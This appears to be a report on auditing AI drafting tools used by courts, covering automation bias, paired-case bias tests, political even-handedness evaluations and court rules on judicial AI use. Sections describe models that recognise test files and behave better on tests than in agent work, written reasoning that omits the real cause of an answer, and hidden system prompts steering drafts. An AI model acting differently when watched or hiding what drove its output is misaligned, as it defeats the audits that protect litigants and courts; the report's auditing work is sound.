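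To test the tool, the researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases. Only some had the Default Assistant. The table shows average accuracy across seven legal requirements, calculated from the published results for each.

| Reviewer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Default Assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the Default Assistant | 94% |

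This experiment answers all three of Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's questions for the same task, which is rare. The tool was accurate and did better than students working without help. Students did better with the tool and took about 26% less time per requirement. The assisted students' one-point advantage over the tool alone could be due to chance.

The tool helped students catch some defects but not others. Students with the tool caught 17 of 18 cases in which the company had asked for more than its original claim allowed, compared with 11 of 18 for students without it. But both groups caught only three of the six cases in which the company had not properly proved that it owned the debt, a defect that should prevent a judgment altogether.

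Students corrected most of the tool's mistakes. They also showed automation bias, accepting some wrong recommendations on questions that students working alone had answered correctly, even though the evidence was one click away. This bias lowered accuracy by less than the tool's correct advice raised it.

The results could be better or worse under court conditions. The students had a checklist and up to ten minutes for each case, and they rejected more defective claims than the court had. Staff with four minutes per case might gain more from the tool, or they might check it less. Trust in the tool can also grow over months of use, which a four-hour session is too short to measure. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

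They also tested whether the defendant's name affected the tool by replacing it throughout 155 case files with names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups, which is good evidence that names alone had little effect on accuracy. The test did not cover other clues to a defendant's group, such as an address. Even with equal accuracy, the tool's errors could tend to favour the company for one group and the debtor for another. The researchers ran this test on the tool alone, so it does not show whether people using it treat defendants equally.

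Most of these requirements have right answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy. But the tool still relies on an interpretation of the law that can change. Some of the court's judges are considering a stricter rule on which business records count as evidence. Worledge and colleagues warn that software built around current practice can make such a change harder, because someone has to rewrite and retest the software.

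### When people accept the software's advice

Explaining a recommendation does not reliably prevent automation bias. Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. Links to evidence that people can check seem to work better. Worledge and colleagues also cite Aileen Nielsen and colleagues (2024), who gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyse. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Links help less when a draft is one-sided, because they don't lead to the facts it leaves out.

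Whether people see advice before or after forming their own view also matters. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record provisional findings before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept advice about meals, including having them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked the most effective designs least.

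Neither experiment involved judges. If the results carry over, a judge who writes down a provisional view first will be less influenced by a draft that leans toward one outcome, but she will also ignore some good corrections. In Los Angeles, those corrections were the main benefit. Deciding first therefore makes more sense for open questions, where the tool cannot supply a right answer, than for checking dates and sums.

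A model might also change what its users believe. Aldahoul and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position, but this effect came from conversations in which the researchers had instructed the model to argue for one side. Those conversations moved voters more than ten points further than conversations without that instruction. In the uninstructed conversations, the researchers detected no effect and could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter. People who followed the news closely were no harder to persuade than others, but voters moved less when a model argued against their own party.

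For a court, this suggests that a hidden system prompt favouring one side is more dangerous than any leanings a model acquired in training. But the comparison between voters and judges is loose. A voter still has to make up her own mind after a conversation, whereas a judge can put a draft's decision into effect by signing it, even if her opinions have not changed.

Writing with a model may also have more influence than talking to one. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. Those people were more likely to argue for that answer in their posts, and a later survey found that their opinions had shifted towards it. This assistant was steered too, so the experiment doesn't show what an unsteered drafting tool would do.

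### How many outcomes could a lean change?

Suppose a housing court decides 10,000 cases a year and uses AI drafts in 6,000 of them, of which 15%, or 900, are open cases. Suppose also that the software drafts for the landlord in 60% of open cases, when an unbiased tool would do so in 50%. That ten-point difference produces 90 more drafts for the landlord each year. If judges adopt 70% of those 90 drafts, and would otherwise have ruled for the tenant in those cases, 63 tenants a year lose cases they would have won.

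| Input | Assumed value | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an AI draft | 60% | A court can count this, but few have published a figure |
| Open cases | 15% | Unknown, and it depends on how the court defines an open case |
| Lean in open cases | 10 points | Unknown for evictions |
| Tipped drafts that judges adopt | 70% | Unknown |

The 70% comes from the Wisconsin trial, where it measured agreement with a bail score and included decisions that the judge would have made anyway. The figure for drafts could be much lower. In a laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found that people changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. At that rate, the lean would change about six outcomes a year. If judges adopted every draft that the lean had tipped and 30% of the cases were open, it would change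 180.

The estimate also counts only the net change, although gains for some tenants do not compensate those who lose. A ten-point lean could arise because the software tips 15% of open cases towards landlords and 5% towards tenants. It would then change 126 outcomes, 94 or 95 in favour of landlords and 31 or 32 in favour of tenants, for the same net change of 63.

A change of 63 cases in 10,000 would barely show in a court's annual statistics, because it would raise landlords' success rate by only 0.63 percentage points. If landlords won about half of all cases, a randomised trial would need about 100,000 cases with the software and 100,000 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But among open cases with an AI draft, the change would be seven points, and about 800 cases in each group would be enough. Someone would have to mark the open cases before the court randomly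 assigned drafts, because a confident draft can make an open case look settled.

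## Auditing a particular tool before a court adopts it

In the housing court described above, software would draft about 900 open cases a year, so a trial with 800 cases in each group would take nearly two years. During that time, if the software favoured landlords, tenants would lose cases because of it. An audit tests the tool on prepared case files before any judge relies on it. It can show whether the drafts favour one side, though not how judges will respond to them.

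Published audits of tools built for courts seem to be rare. Worledge and colleagues come close with their evaluation of the Default Assistant in Los Angeles, which included a test with changed names. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) is broader, with a framework that covers 65 features of a case, but it tests 16 general-purpose models rather than a product that a court uses. It found inconsistency and bias across the models, most of all on demographic features. Newer and larger models did not do significantly better. A comparison of 16 models could miss a moderate improvement, but the result gives a court no reason to skip an audit just because a tool runs on the latest model.

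### The standard and the parts of the tool

The court first chooses among the five standards discussed earlier and writes its choice down. The tests below assume that the court wants the tool to follow binding law on settled questions and to be even-handed on open ones.

The auditor then lists every part of the tool that could carry values into a draft.

| Part | How it could favour landlords | How to test it |
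|---|---|---|
| Base model | It learned from rulings that landlords mostly won | Swap in another model and keep everything else the same |
| Post-training | Raters preferred short, firm orders | Compare with the version before post-training, if the vendor will supply it |
| System prompt | It recommends eviction unless the tenant proves the defect | Remove the instruction and rerun the files |
| Document collection | Landlords' lawyers wrote most of the briefs | Supply a balanced set of precedents by hand |
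| Interface | It shows a finished order first and contrary cases only after a click | Watch judges use two different layouts |

The auditor should test the whole product first, because that is what judges will use, and change individual parts only to find the source of a bias. If the bias disappears with a balanced set of precedents, the court can fix the tool's collection of precedents and keep the model.

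### What each level of access reveals

A court with an ordinary subscription can send files to the tool and compare the outcomes in its drafts, but this doesn't show what causes any bias in them. The comparison can also miss an instruction that applies only to a kind of case the auditor left out.

An auditor who has the system prompt can find in minutes an instruction that favours one side. Logs record what judges asked, which passages the search returned and which version of the model answered. They might show, for example, that the search returns four precedents favouring landlords for every one favouring tenants. Logs also reveal what judges were thinking about undecided cases, so the auditor should read them inside the court and under a duty of confidence.

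Reading a system prompt is not enough to audit it, because its effects are hard to predict without testing. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the instructions Anthropic publishes to make its Claude models politically even-handed. The models' framing of opposing topics became more consistent, but their answers became less helpful at about the same rate.

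The deepest access is to the model's internals, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to find patterns in these numbers. For instance, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, though imperfectly, in all six models examined.

Measuring a model's internals can reveal a change that doesn't show in its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. As the harmful share grew, its internal readings moved steadily, but its answers to test questions still looked normal at 75% and changed only at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers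 moved steadily too.

An auditor can therefore learn some of this without access to the model's internals, by testing the tool with reasoning on and off. Internal access would also help a court less than the experiment suggests, because the published readings track general traits and nobody appears to have built one that detects a bias toward landlords. Vendors of closed models don't give outside evaluators this access, so a court could count on it only with a model whose weights it can download. The system prompt and the logs are more useful to demand in a contract.

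### Case files the model has not seen

A model may do well on a published case because its training data covered that case, so the auditor needs new material. The auditor can change details in old cases. Liu altered the names, settings and amounts in published scenarios for this reason. The auditor can also use cases decided after the model's training ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives June 2026 as the limit of the model's knowledge, so a ruling from July 2026 would be new to it. A tool with retrieval could still find that ruling in its collection, so the auditor has to remove it before testing.

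The vendor should not see the case files used to test its tool. In Los Angeles, researchers developed a tool on 20 cases and kept 168 for testing. They also had law students label every case from scratch, because the court's decisions were hurried and too unreliable to test the tool against.

Judges can suggest the obvious features to vary, such as a party's name, sex or job. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for others. A language model read 30 sample files and proposed features that might matter, and software then wrote versions of each file with and without them. The paper reports tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which found effects that earlier manual studies had not covered. One was an effect of how formally an applicant writes. A housing court should test for this effect, because tenants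 without lawyers often write informally. The test should compare a formal and an informal letter that make the same argument from the same facts.

Someone has to read the pairs before using them, because the software can produce unlikely combinations. In one loan application, it gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. The way a feature appears in the file also matters. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled gender through pronouns, first names or explicit labels, and a model could show a preference with one signal and none with another. An audit should also look for shifts in both directions, because the preferences ran in ways an auditor might not expect. In the hiring test, most of the gender effects favoured women and all of the listed race effects favoured Black applicants.

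### A paired-case test with 400 pairs

Suppose the auditor prepares two versions of each of 400 open eviction files. In the first, the landlord is a property company, and in the second, he is a retired teacher who lets one flat. The statute treats both landlords alike. The auditor sends all 800 files to the tool in separate sessions and records which party wins in each draft.

| | Tenant wins against the teacher | Tenant loses to the teacher |
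|---|---|---|
| **Tenant wins against the company** | 160 | 36 |
| **Tenant loses to the company** | 16 | 188 |

The tenant wins 196 drafts against the company (49%) and 176 against the teacher (44%), a net shift of 5 points. In 348 pairs the landlord's identity made no difference to the result. The evidence is in the other 52. If identity had no effect, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 26 of each. The actual split is 36 to 16. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is:

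(36 − 16)² / (36 + 16) = 400 / 52 = 7.7

(The 400 in this line is 20 squared, not the number of pairs.) If identity had no effect, a statistic of 7.7 or more would occur in roughly one in 180 audits (a probability, p, of about 0.006). The shift is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 8.5 points.

Using the same file twice makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had used 400 files about companies and 400 unrelated files about teachers, success rates of 49% and 44% would have given a p-value of about 0.16, and most readers would have dismissed the difference as chance.

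Some of the 52 changes may be noise. Random changes go both ways equally often, so they don't create a net shift, but they make a real shift harder to detect. The auditor can measure this noise by sending identical files twice, which Kaplan calls a null test.

The paired-case test shows whether one feature affects the result, but not whether the tool favors one side overall. A tool that drafted all 800 rulings for the landlord would have a net shift of zero. To detect an overall lean, the court has to compare how often tenants win in the tool's drafts with how often they win when human judges decide the same files.

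### Why a smaller test can miss the shift

A test's power is its chance of detecting a shift that really exists. Auditors usually aim for 80%. The number of pairs this takes depends on the net shift, s, and on the share of pairs in which the result changes, d:

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − s²))² / s²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to 80% power. In the example, d is 0.13 and s is 0.05, so the two terms in the bracket are 0.707 and 0.300. The square of their sum is 1.014, and dividing that by 0.0025 gives about 406 pairs.

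| Pairs tested | Chance of detecting a 5-point shift |
|---|---|
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 400 | 79% |
| 800 | 98% |

A court with 100 pairs would probably miss the shift. At the same rates, it would see 9 changes one way and 4 the other, which gives a statistic of 25/13, or 1.9, and a p of about 0.17. The court might then report no significant difference, although the tool had the same fault. With 100 pairs, a shift must be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

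Running the same files repeatedly doesn't solve this. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings but treated the six answers as one unit, because answers to the same question tend to agree. For the same reason, running 20 pairs 20 times gives less information than running 400 different pairs. A more erratic tool needs an even larger test. If the result changed in 26% of pairs instead of 13%, the court would need about 814 pairs.

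Most audits will test several features, which raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten features and a 5% risk on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. To correct for this, Arcuschin and colleagues divided the 5% by the number of features tested. For ten features the limit becomes 0.005, so the example's p-value of just under 0.006 is no longer significant. Keeping 80% power under the stricter limit takes about 690 pairs for each feature, and smaller shifts require more. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 files per feature, and in hiring they found shifts of about three to five points. Few courts could prepare that many files alone, so courts that apply the same law should build and share one test set.

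### How developers test political even-handedness

AI developers have used paired tests to check for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, the first request is to defend the Democrats' healthcare policy and the second is to defend the Republicans'. A language model grades whether the two answers have similar depth, engagement and evidence. It also records whether each answer mentions opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

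Scores for even-handedness ranged from 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic's own two models scored 94% and 95%. The comparison was not quite equal, because some models ran with their system prompts and others without. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for the model before it. A Claude model did the grading, and with scores so close to the maximum, the test can no longer distinguish well between the best models.

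OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. A model grades the answers for five faults, including covering only one side. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal questions affecting the answers most. A court could run a similar test by rewriting one party's brief in angrier language and checking whether the tool's draft changes.

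Phan and colleagues show how much an auditor can miss by relying on a single score. They asked models to praise and to criticise 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. A grader then compared how the two answers were framed, using a list of 38 techniques, such as leaving out context and demanding more proof from one side. They also ran Anthropic's test.

| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test | Consistency of framing |
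|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after training for consistency | 98% | 61.5% |

The two columns use different scales, so 38% does not mean that 62% of GPT-5.5's answers were biased. The paired subjects are also not exact mirror images, and an honest critic would not make identical complaints about socialism and capitalism. The gap is still a warning, because a model can help both sides equally often while describing them in unequal terms. The result in the last row is encouraging because it took only about 1,000 training prompts. But Phan and colleagues used the same list of techniques to train the model and to grade it, so some of the gain in the framing column was expected.

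None of these scores measures how a tool will treat tenants. The questions concern American politics, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that models that look partisan on such questions can look moderate on court cases. The requests are also short and come without a case file. OpenAI left web search out of its test because search relies on separate systems for finding and choosing sources, but a legal drafting tool depends on such a system. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's grading method across languages and reports that models' neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt, so a bilingual court should test in both of its languages.

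Fairness also means something different in law than in politics. A test of political fairness gives a tool a higher score if its answers are equally strong for both sides, but a court would not want that where binding precedent favours one side.

The test's design transfers to a particular tool better than its scores do. For each open case, the auditor can ask the tool for two drafts, one ordering eviction and one dismissing the claim, and compare their quality. Phan and colleagues warn that a model can get a high score for balance by hedging everything, so the auditor should also check that each draft is good enough for a judge to sign.

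### Having lawyers rate the drafts

A draft can reach a permissible result and still omit relevant facts, such as a tenant's two telephone calls. Omissions are hard for software to score because the draft contains no text to flag. One remedy is for lawyers to agree, before anyone runs the tool, on a list of the facts and precedents that a fair draft for each file should mention. A reader then checks each draft against the list. This catches only the omissions that somebody foresaw, and the lawyers may disagree about what belongs on the list. In the tenant's case, for example, the parties dispute whether earlier arrears are relevant.

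Lawyers should also rate whole drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. The group should include lawyers who usually act for landlords and lawyers who usually act for tenants, and some of the drafts should be by human clerks. Suppose tenants' lawyers call 40% of the tool's drafts unfair to their side but only 20% of the clerks' drafts, while landlords' lawyers object to 20% of each. The lawyers' sympathies affect how they rate both sets of drafts, so the extra objections are probably due to the tool.

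The law students who labelled the cases in Los Angeles spent about 14 minutes on each. At that pace, having three people rate each of 200 drafts would take about 140 hours in total, so most courts would have to rate a sample.

Language models cost less than human graders and agree with one another more often. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not fulfil the request. For a court, disagreement between landlords' and tenants' lawyers is useful because it shows which drafts one side would find unfair.

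### Why the tool's own reasons are not enough

Checking the drafts for improper reasons would be quicker, but it can miss bias. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same loan applications with the applicant's religion changed. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one answer and as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the other. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of its responses.

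About a third of the biases reported in the study have confidence intervals that include zero, so some of the smaller ones may not be real. The tasks were also simple yes-or-no decisions outside the law.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects cases in which the written reasoning doesn't match the process that produced the answer. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure, 13, without mentioning the correction. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that most claims that such mismatches are widespread rest on overinterpreting one kind of test, in which researchers plant a hint and check whether the model mentions it. An explanation can omit the hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning accurately.

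A court doesn't have to settle this dispute. A mostly accurate explanation can still leave out that the tenant's religion tipped the result, which an appeal court would need to know. Checking the logic of the reasons won't reveal the omission. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias, found logically correct chains of reasoning that still ended in biased answers. The audit should therefore rely on how results change between paired files and treat the written reasons as clues.

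### When the model recognises a test

Paired files give misleading results if the model treats test files differently from real ones. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big American developers in the study was better at telling them apart than that company's older models.

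Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their figures measure what models can recognise, not whether they act on it. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Kaplan found that his most test-like questions gave much the same results as the others. But he also describes an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which extra safety training on chat-style questions made a model behave well on chat-style tests, while it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A tool could similarly treat the parties fairly in a short, tidy scenario that resembles a published bias test, but less fairly in a 55-page file of scanned letters.

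The auditor can reduce this risk by making the test files look like ordinary work, with poor scans and irrelevant pages, and by sending them through the same interface judges will use. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A court could measure this by asking the model whether each file looks like a test, and then rewrite the files the model identifies.

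### Setting the pass mark

The court should set its pass mark before it sees any results, so that nobody can adjust it to suit a tool the court already wants. It should not pass a tool just because the audit found no significant shift, since a very small audit will rarely find one. Kaplan's method avoids this problem by having the auditor report how large a shift the test could have missed when it detects nothing.

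For example, the court could tolerate a shift of up to 5 points and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie within that limit. The tool in the worked example would fail because its interval reaches 8.5 points. A tool tested on 400 pairs, with the same share of changed results and no net shift, would have an interval of about 3.5 points either way and would pass. With only 100 pairs, the interval would be about 7 points either way, so even a tool with no net shift would fail. This rule gives a vendor that wants approval a reason to pay for a large enough test.

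The 5-point limit is a value judgement, and a court may want a stricter one for some features. But the paired-case test at least has a clear target, because changing a feature that the law treats as irrelevant should have no effect.

An overall lean has no such target. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term because it implies a deviation from neutrality, which is poorly defined. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity do not get a perfect score on its test. Phan and colleagues trained their model towards the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and they warn that the model will learn any unevenness between the two answers as balance.

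The best available substitute is the range of results among the court's own judges. If each judge decided the same 400 files and tenants won between 35% and 60% of the time, depending on the judge, a tool at 44% to 49% would fall within that range. This is limited assurance, because a tool at 35% would also fall within it but would influence drafts across the whole court, not just one judge's cases. The court should therefore require the tool to be closer to the middle of the range than it would expect of any one judge.

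### Testing again after an update

A pass applies only to the version that the auditor tested. Kaplan points out that providers update models without renaming them, and cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The vendor can also change the system prompt, and the document collection changes whenever the court adds new rulings.

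The court can reuse its paired-case method to check an update. It runs the same 400 files through the old and new versions, counts how many results moved towards landlords and how many towards tenants, and compares the two counts with McNemar's test, as before. The auditor should first run the old version twice to see how many results change without an update. If a model grades the results, its bias matters less here than in the first audit, because it affects the ratings of both versions in the same way and mostly cancels out.

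The auditor should look at each kind of case separately. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful training clearly changed the model's behaviour on two of seven dimensions, but the overall score did not move. A housing court might similarly miss a change that affects only tenants without lawyers. The record should also state whether the model's reasoning was on, because a vendor may shorten or disable it to save money. Kaplan's experiments show that a standard test can miss such changes, but not how often ordinary updates cause them, because he used two small models deliberately trained on bad advice.

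To make these checks possible, the contract should require the vendor to give notice of every change and to keep the old version available until the new one passes. The court should also replace some of the test files each year. Once a vendor has seen the files, it can tune the tool to them, and a good score becomes weaker evidence of how the tool will perform on the cases judges receive.

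## What courts allow judges to hand to AI

Few courts must run an audit like this before they adopt a drafting tool. The rules that courts and legislatures have written since 2020 mostly specify which tasks a judge may give to AI, which products she may use and who is responsible for mistakes. Nearly all let AI assist a judge but forbid it to decide a case, though they differ on what counts as deciding.

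### How binding the rules are

Quebec has some of the strictest wording, but it is not binding. On 31 August 2026, the chief judges of the province's courts signed the Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, common guidelines on AI that generates text or other content. The guidelines list purposes for which judges must not use it, but the preamble classes the whole text as recommendations. Chief judges have limited power to tell a colleague how to write a judgment, which probably explains why the wording is strict but not binding. According to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), a ruling that cited non-existent cases had made work on the guidelines more urgent.

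The US federal courts have only interim guidance on AI. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts, which provides their central services, sent it to all federal judges and staff on 31 July 2025. The guidance offers "non-technical suggestions" to use until a permanent policy exists, according to the office's letter to the Senate (2025). Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, as Judge Rodriguez explains in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

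Federal rulemaking has concentrated on machine-generated evidence. A proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would let courts screen such evidence when a party offers it without an expert witness. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary AI Rule Draws Fire As Judges Get Deepfakes Survey*, reports extensive objections at a January hearing. By the autumn, officials were close to shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The rule would not have covered a judge's own drafting, so the interim guidance would have remained the main federal text on that subject even if the rule had been adopted.

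The New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced an interim policy that binds judges and staff. The Judicial Council of California (2025) adopted rule 10.430, which requires any court that permits generative AI to have a written policy. The rule covers judges only in their administrative work. The council also adopted a separate, advisory standard that applies when judges decide cases.

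| Place | Text | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | Guidelines for judges | 31 August 2026 | Recommendations |
| US federal courts | Interim guidance | 31 July 2025 | Suggestions, plus local policies |
| New York | Interim policy | 10 October 2025 | Binding on judges and staff |
| California | Rule 10.430 and a standard for judges | 18 July 2025 | Rule binding, standard advisory |
| England and Wales | Guidance and a position statement | 31 October 2025 and 9 October 2026 | Guidance and policy |
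| Brazil | Resolution 615 | 11 March 2025 | Binding |
| China | Two Supreme People's Court opinions | July 2020 and December 2022 | Instructions to lower courts |
| Kerala, India | Policy for district courts | July 2025 | Binding on judges and staff |
| European Union | AI Act | 2024 | Binding, but the main duties for court tools start in December 2027 |

### Which tasks judges may hand over

Quebec's guidelines allow a judge to use AI to do administrative work, arrange facts she has already selected into a chronology, search a document she supplies, and write a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document. She may also have it correct, rephrase or translate text she has written. The guidelines bar her from using it to reason about the law, analyse the facts, weigh evidence, choose the outcome or write any part of the reasons.

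Under the guidelines, judges may use AI to revise text they have written, except draft judgments. CFJC Today's account of the guidelines includes the permission but omits the exception. Judges should also keep their notes on pending cases, and anything confidential or identifiable, out of the software. To get a summary of the tenant's testimony in the eviction case, a judge would first have to remove the names. According to a self-assessment form attached to the guidelines, very little material from a case under deliberation falls outside the protected categories.

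Quebec's Superior Court had gone further a year earlier, in a closed trial that let about 20 judges use AI for legal research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deliberation (Millán, 2025, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*). The court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports 22 volunteers, about 11% of its judges. The August guidelines give the lack of an authorised, secure tool as a reason for caution, but leave room for a specialised tool that passes a rigorous evaluation. A secure tool would resolve the confidentiality concern but not the guidelines' other objection, that judging is an exclusively human act.

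In its October 2025 guidance for England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary lists summaries, presentations and administrative work as potentially useful applications of AI, and advises against using it for legal research and legal analysis. It advises against analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". A restriction based on ability becomes harder to defend as models improve, and GPT-5's perfect score on the choice-of-law case already counts against this one, at least for straightforward disputes.

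The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, has a firmer basis because it concerns who has the authority to decide. AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. The government plans to test AI assistants for Crown Court judges, who hear serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News lists legal research among the assistants' tasks, although the judges' own guidance still advises against using AI for it.

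The other rules also differ on legal research. According to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*, the court bars generative AI from decision-making but lets approved tools help with research, summaries, chronologies and proofreading. Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025), a non-binding list, accepts drafting routine administrative orders and doing research with a tool trained on a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities. Quebec's guidelines allow only a search of closed sources that the judge has chosen. None of these texts addresses the order in which a research tool presents opposing precedents, which could affect an open case more than a wrong citation would.

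Kerala's High Court wrote one of India's first policies on the use of AI in courts, which applies to judges and staff in the state's district courts. It forbids them to use AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. Each court must record every use of an AI tool and how someone checked the result.

Brazil's rules are based on how dangerous a use of AI is rather than on a list of tasks. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which oversees the country's courts, set them out in *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The resolution took effect 120 days after publication and gave courts a year to adapt existing tools. It bans software whose results a person cannot review, software that recognises emotions from biometric data, and software that ranks people by behaviour or social position to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. Courts also may not justify a ruling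 with software that assesses personal characteristics or behaviour to predict crime. That ban would probably cover the risk scores that American judges consult at bail hearings.

### Who approves a tool

English judges may use only approved AI products. A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, examines legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can go ahead. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the features an approved tool must have: storage of data in the United Kingdom, business-grade data protection and no access to the web. These features concern where information goes, so a tool could have all three and still recommend eviction in most close cases.

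New York also limits judges and staff to certain models. Its policy covers personal devices as well as court ones when people use them for official work, according to CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. Clough (2025) reports in *California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* that each California court may adopt or ban the technology. Local choice protects courts from a bad central decision, but it also leaves small courts to evaluate software that few of them have the staff to test.

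In Brazil a national committee can restrict a commercial product, change a tool's risk category and order an audit. Judges and council officials vote on the committee. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote, so the people most likely to notice that a tool favours landlords cannot decide what happens to it. But if there are signs that a tool violates fundamental rights, the bar association and prosecutors can see its impact assessment and ask the committee to consider an audit.

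A Brazilian judge whose court offers no suitable tool may subscribe to one herself. She must take training first, keep sealed material out of the tool unless it is anonymised or properly protected, avoid every high-risk use, and report her use to the court. She can choose a product more freely than an English judge can, but she is more restricted in how she uses it.

The resolution also helps with the unannounced updates that make old audits unreliable. Electronic case systems must show which AI models and versions they use, and courts must revise this list at least once a year or after any significant change. For a closed product, a court can leave the source code out of the national register, but it must name the models, databases and suppliers. These duties are useful only if the vendor tells the court about changes.

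International bodies have also issued advice that courts don't have to follow. UNESCO (2024), the United Nations' educational and cultural agency, consulted the public on guidelines for courts and published the final version in December 2025. Under the guidelines, institutions should assess a system's effect on human rights before adopting it and keep it open to audit, and judges should not let it replace their own reasoning. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drafted guidelines under which AI output never binds a judge and courts' tools remain under public control.

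### What judges must check

All of these court systems make the judge responsible for the result, and most require her to verify it. The US interim guidance recommends independently verifying all AI output. In Quebec, checking a summary means going back to the recording, transcript or original document. English judges must review and approve each output and always read the underlying documents.

Verification catches invented cases and wrong dates, but it doesn't catch a slant, as the two eviction drafts show. The English duty to read the documents is more useful, because a judge who reads the file will learn of the tenant's two unanswered telephone calls. Even then, she may already have accepted the draft's account of what matters.

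Quebec's self-assessment form has a better safeguard against this. On it, the judge answers whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool, kept a record of that analysis, and avoided using the output as a starting point for her reasons. The experiments with radiologists suggest that this order would reduce the influence of bad advice, though judges would also ignore some good advice. But the form is optional, and a judge may discard it.

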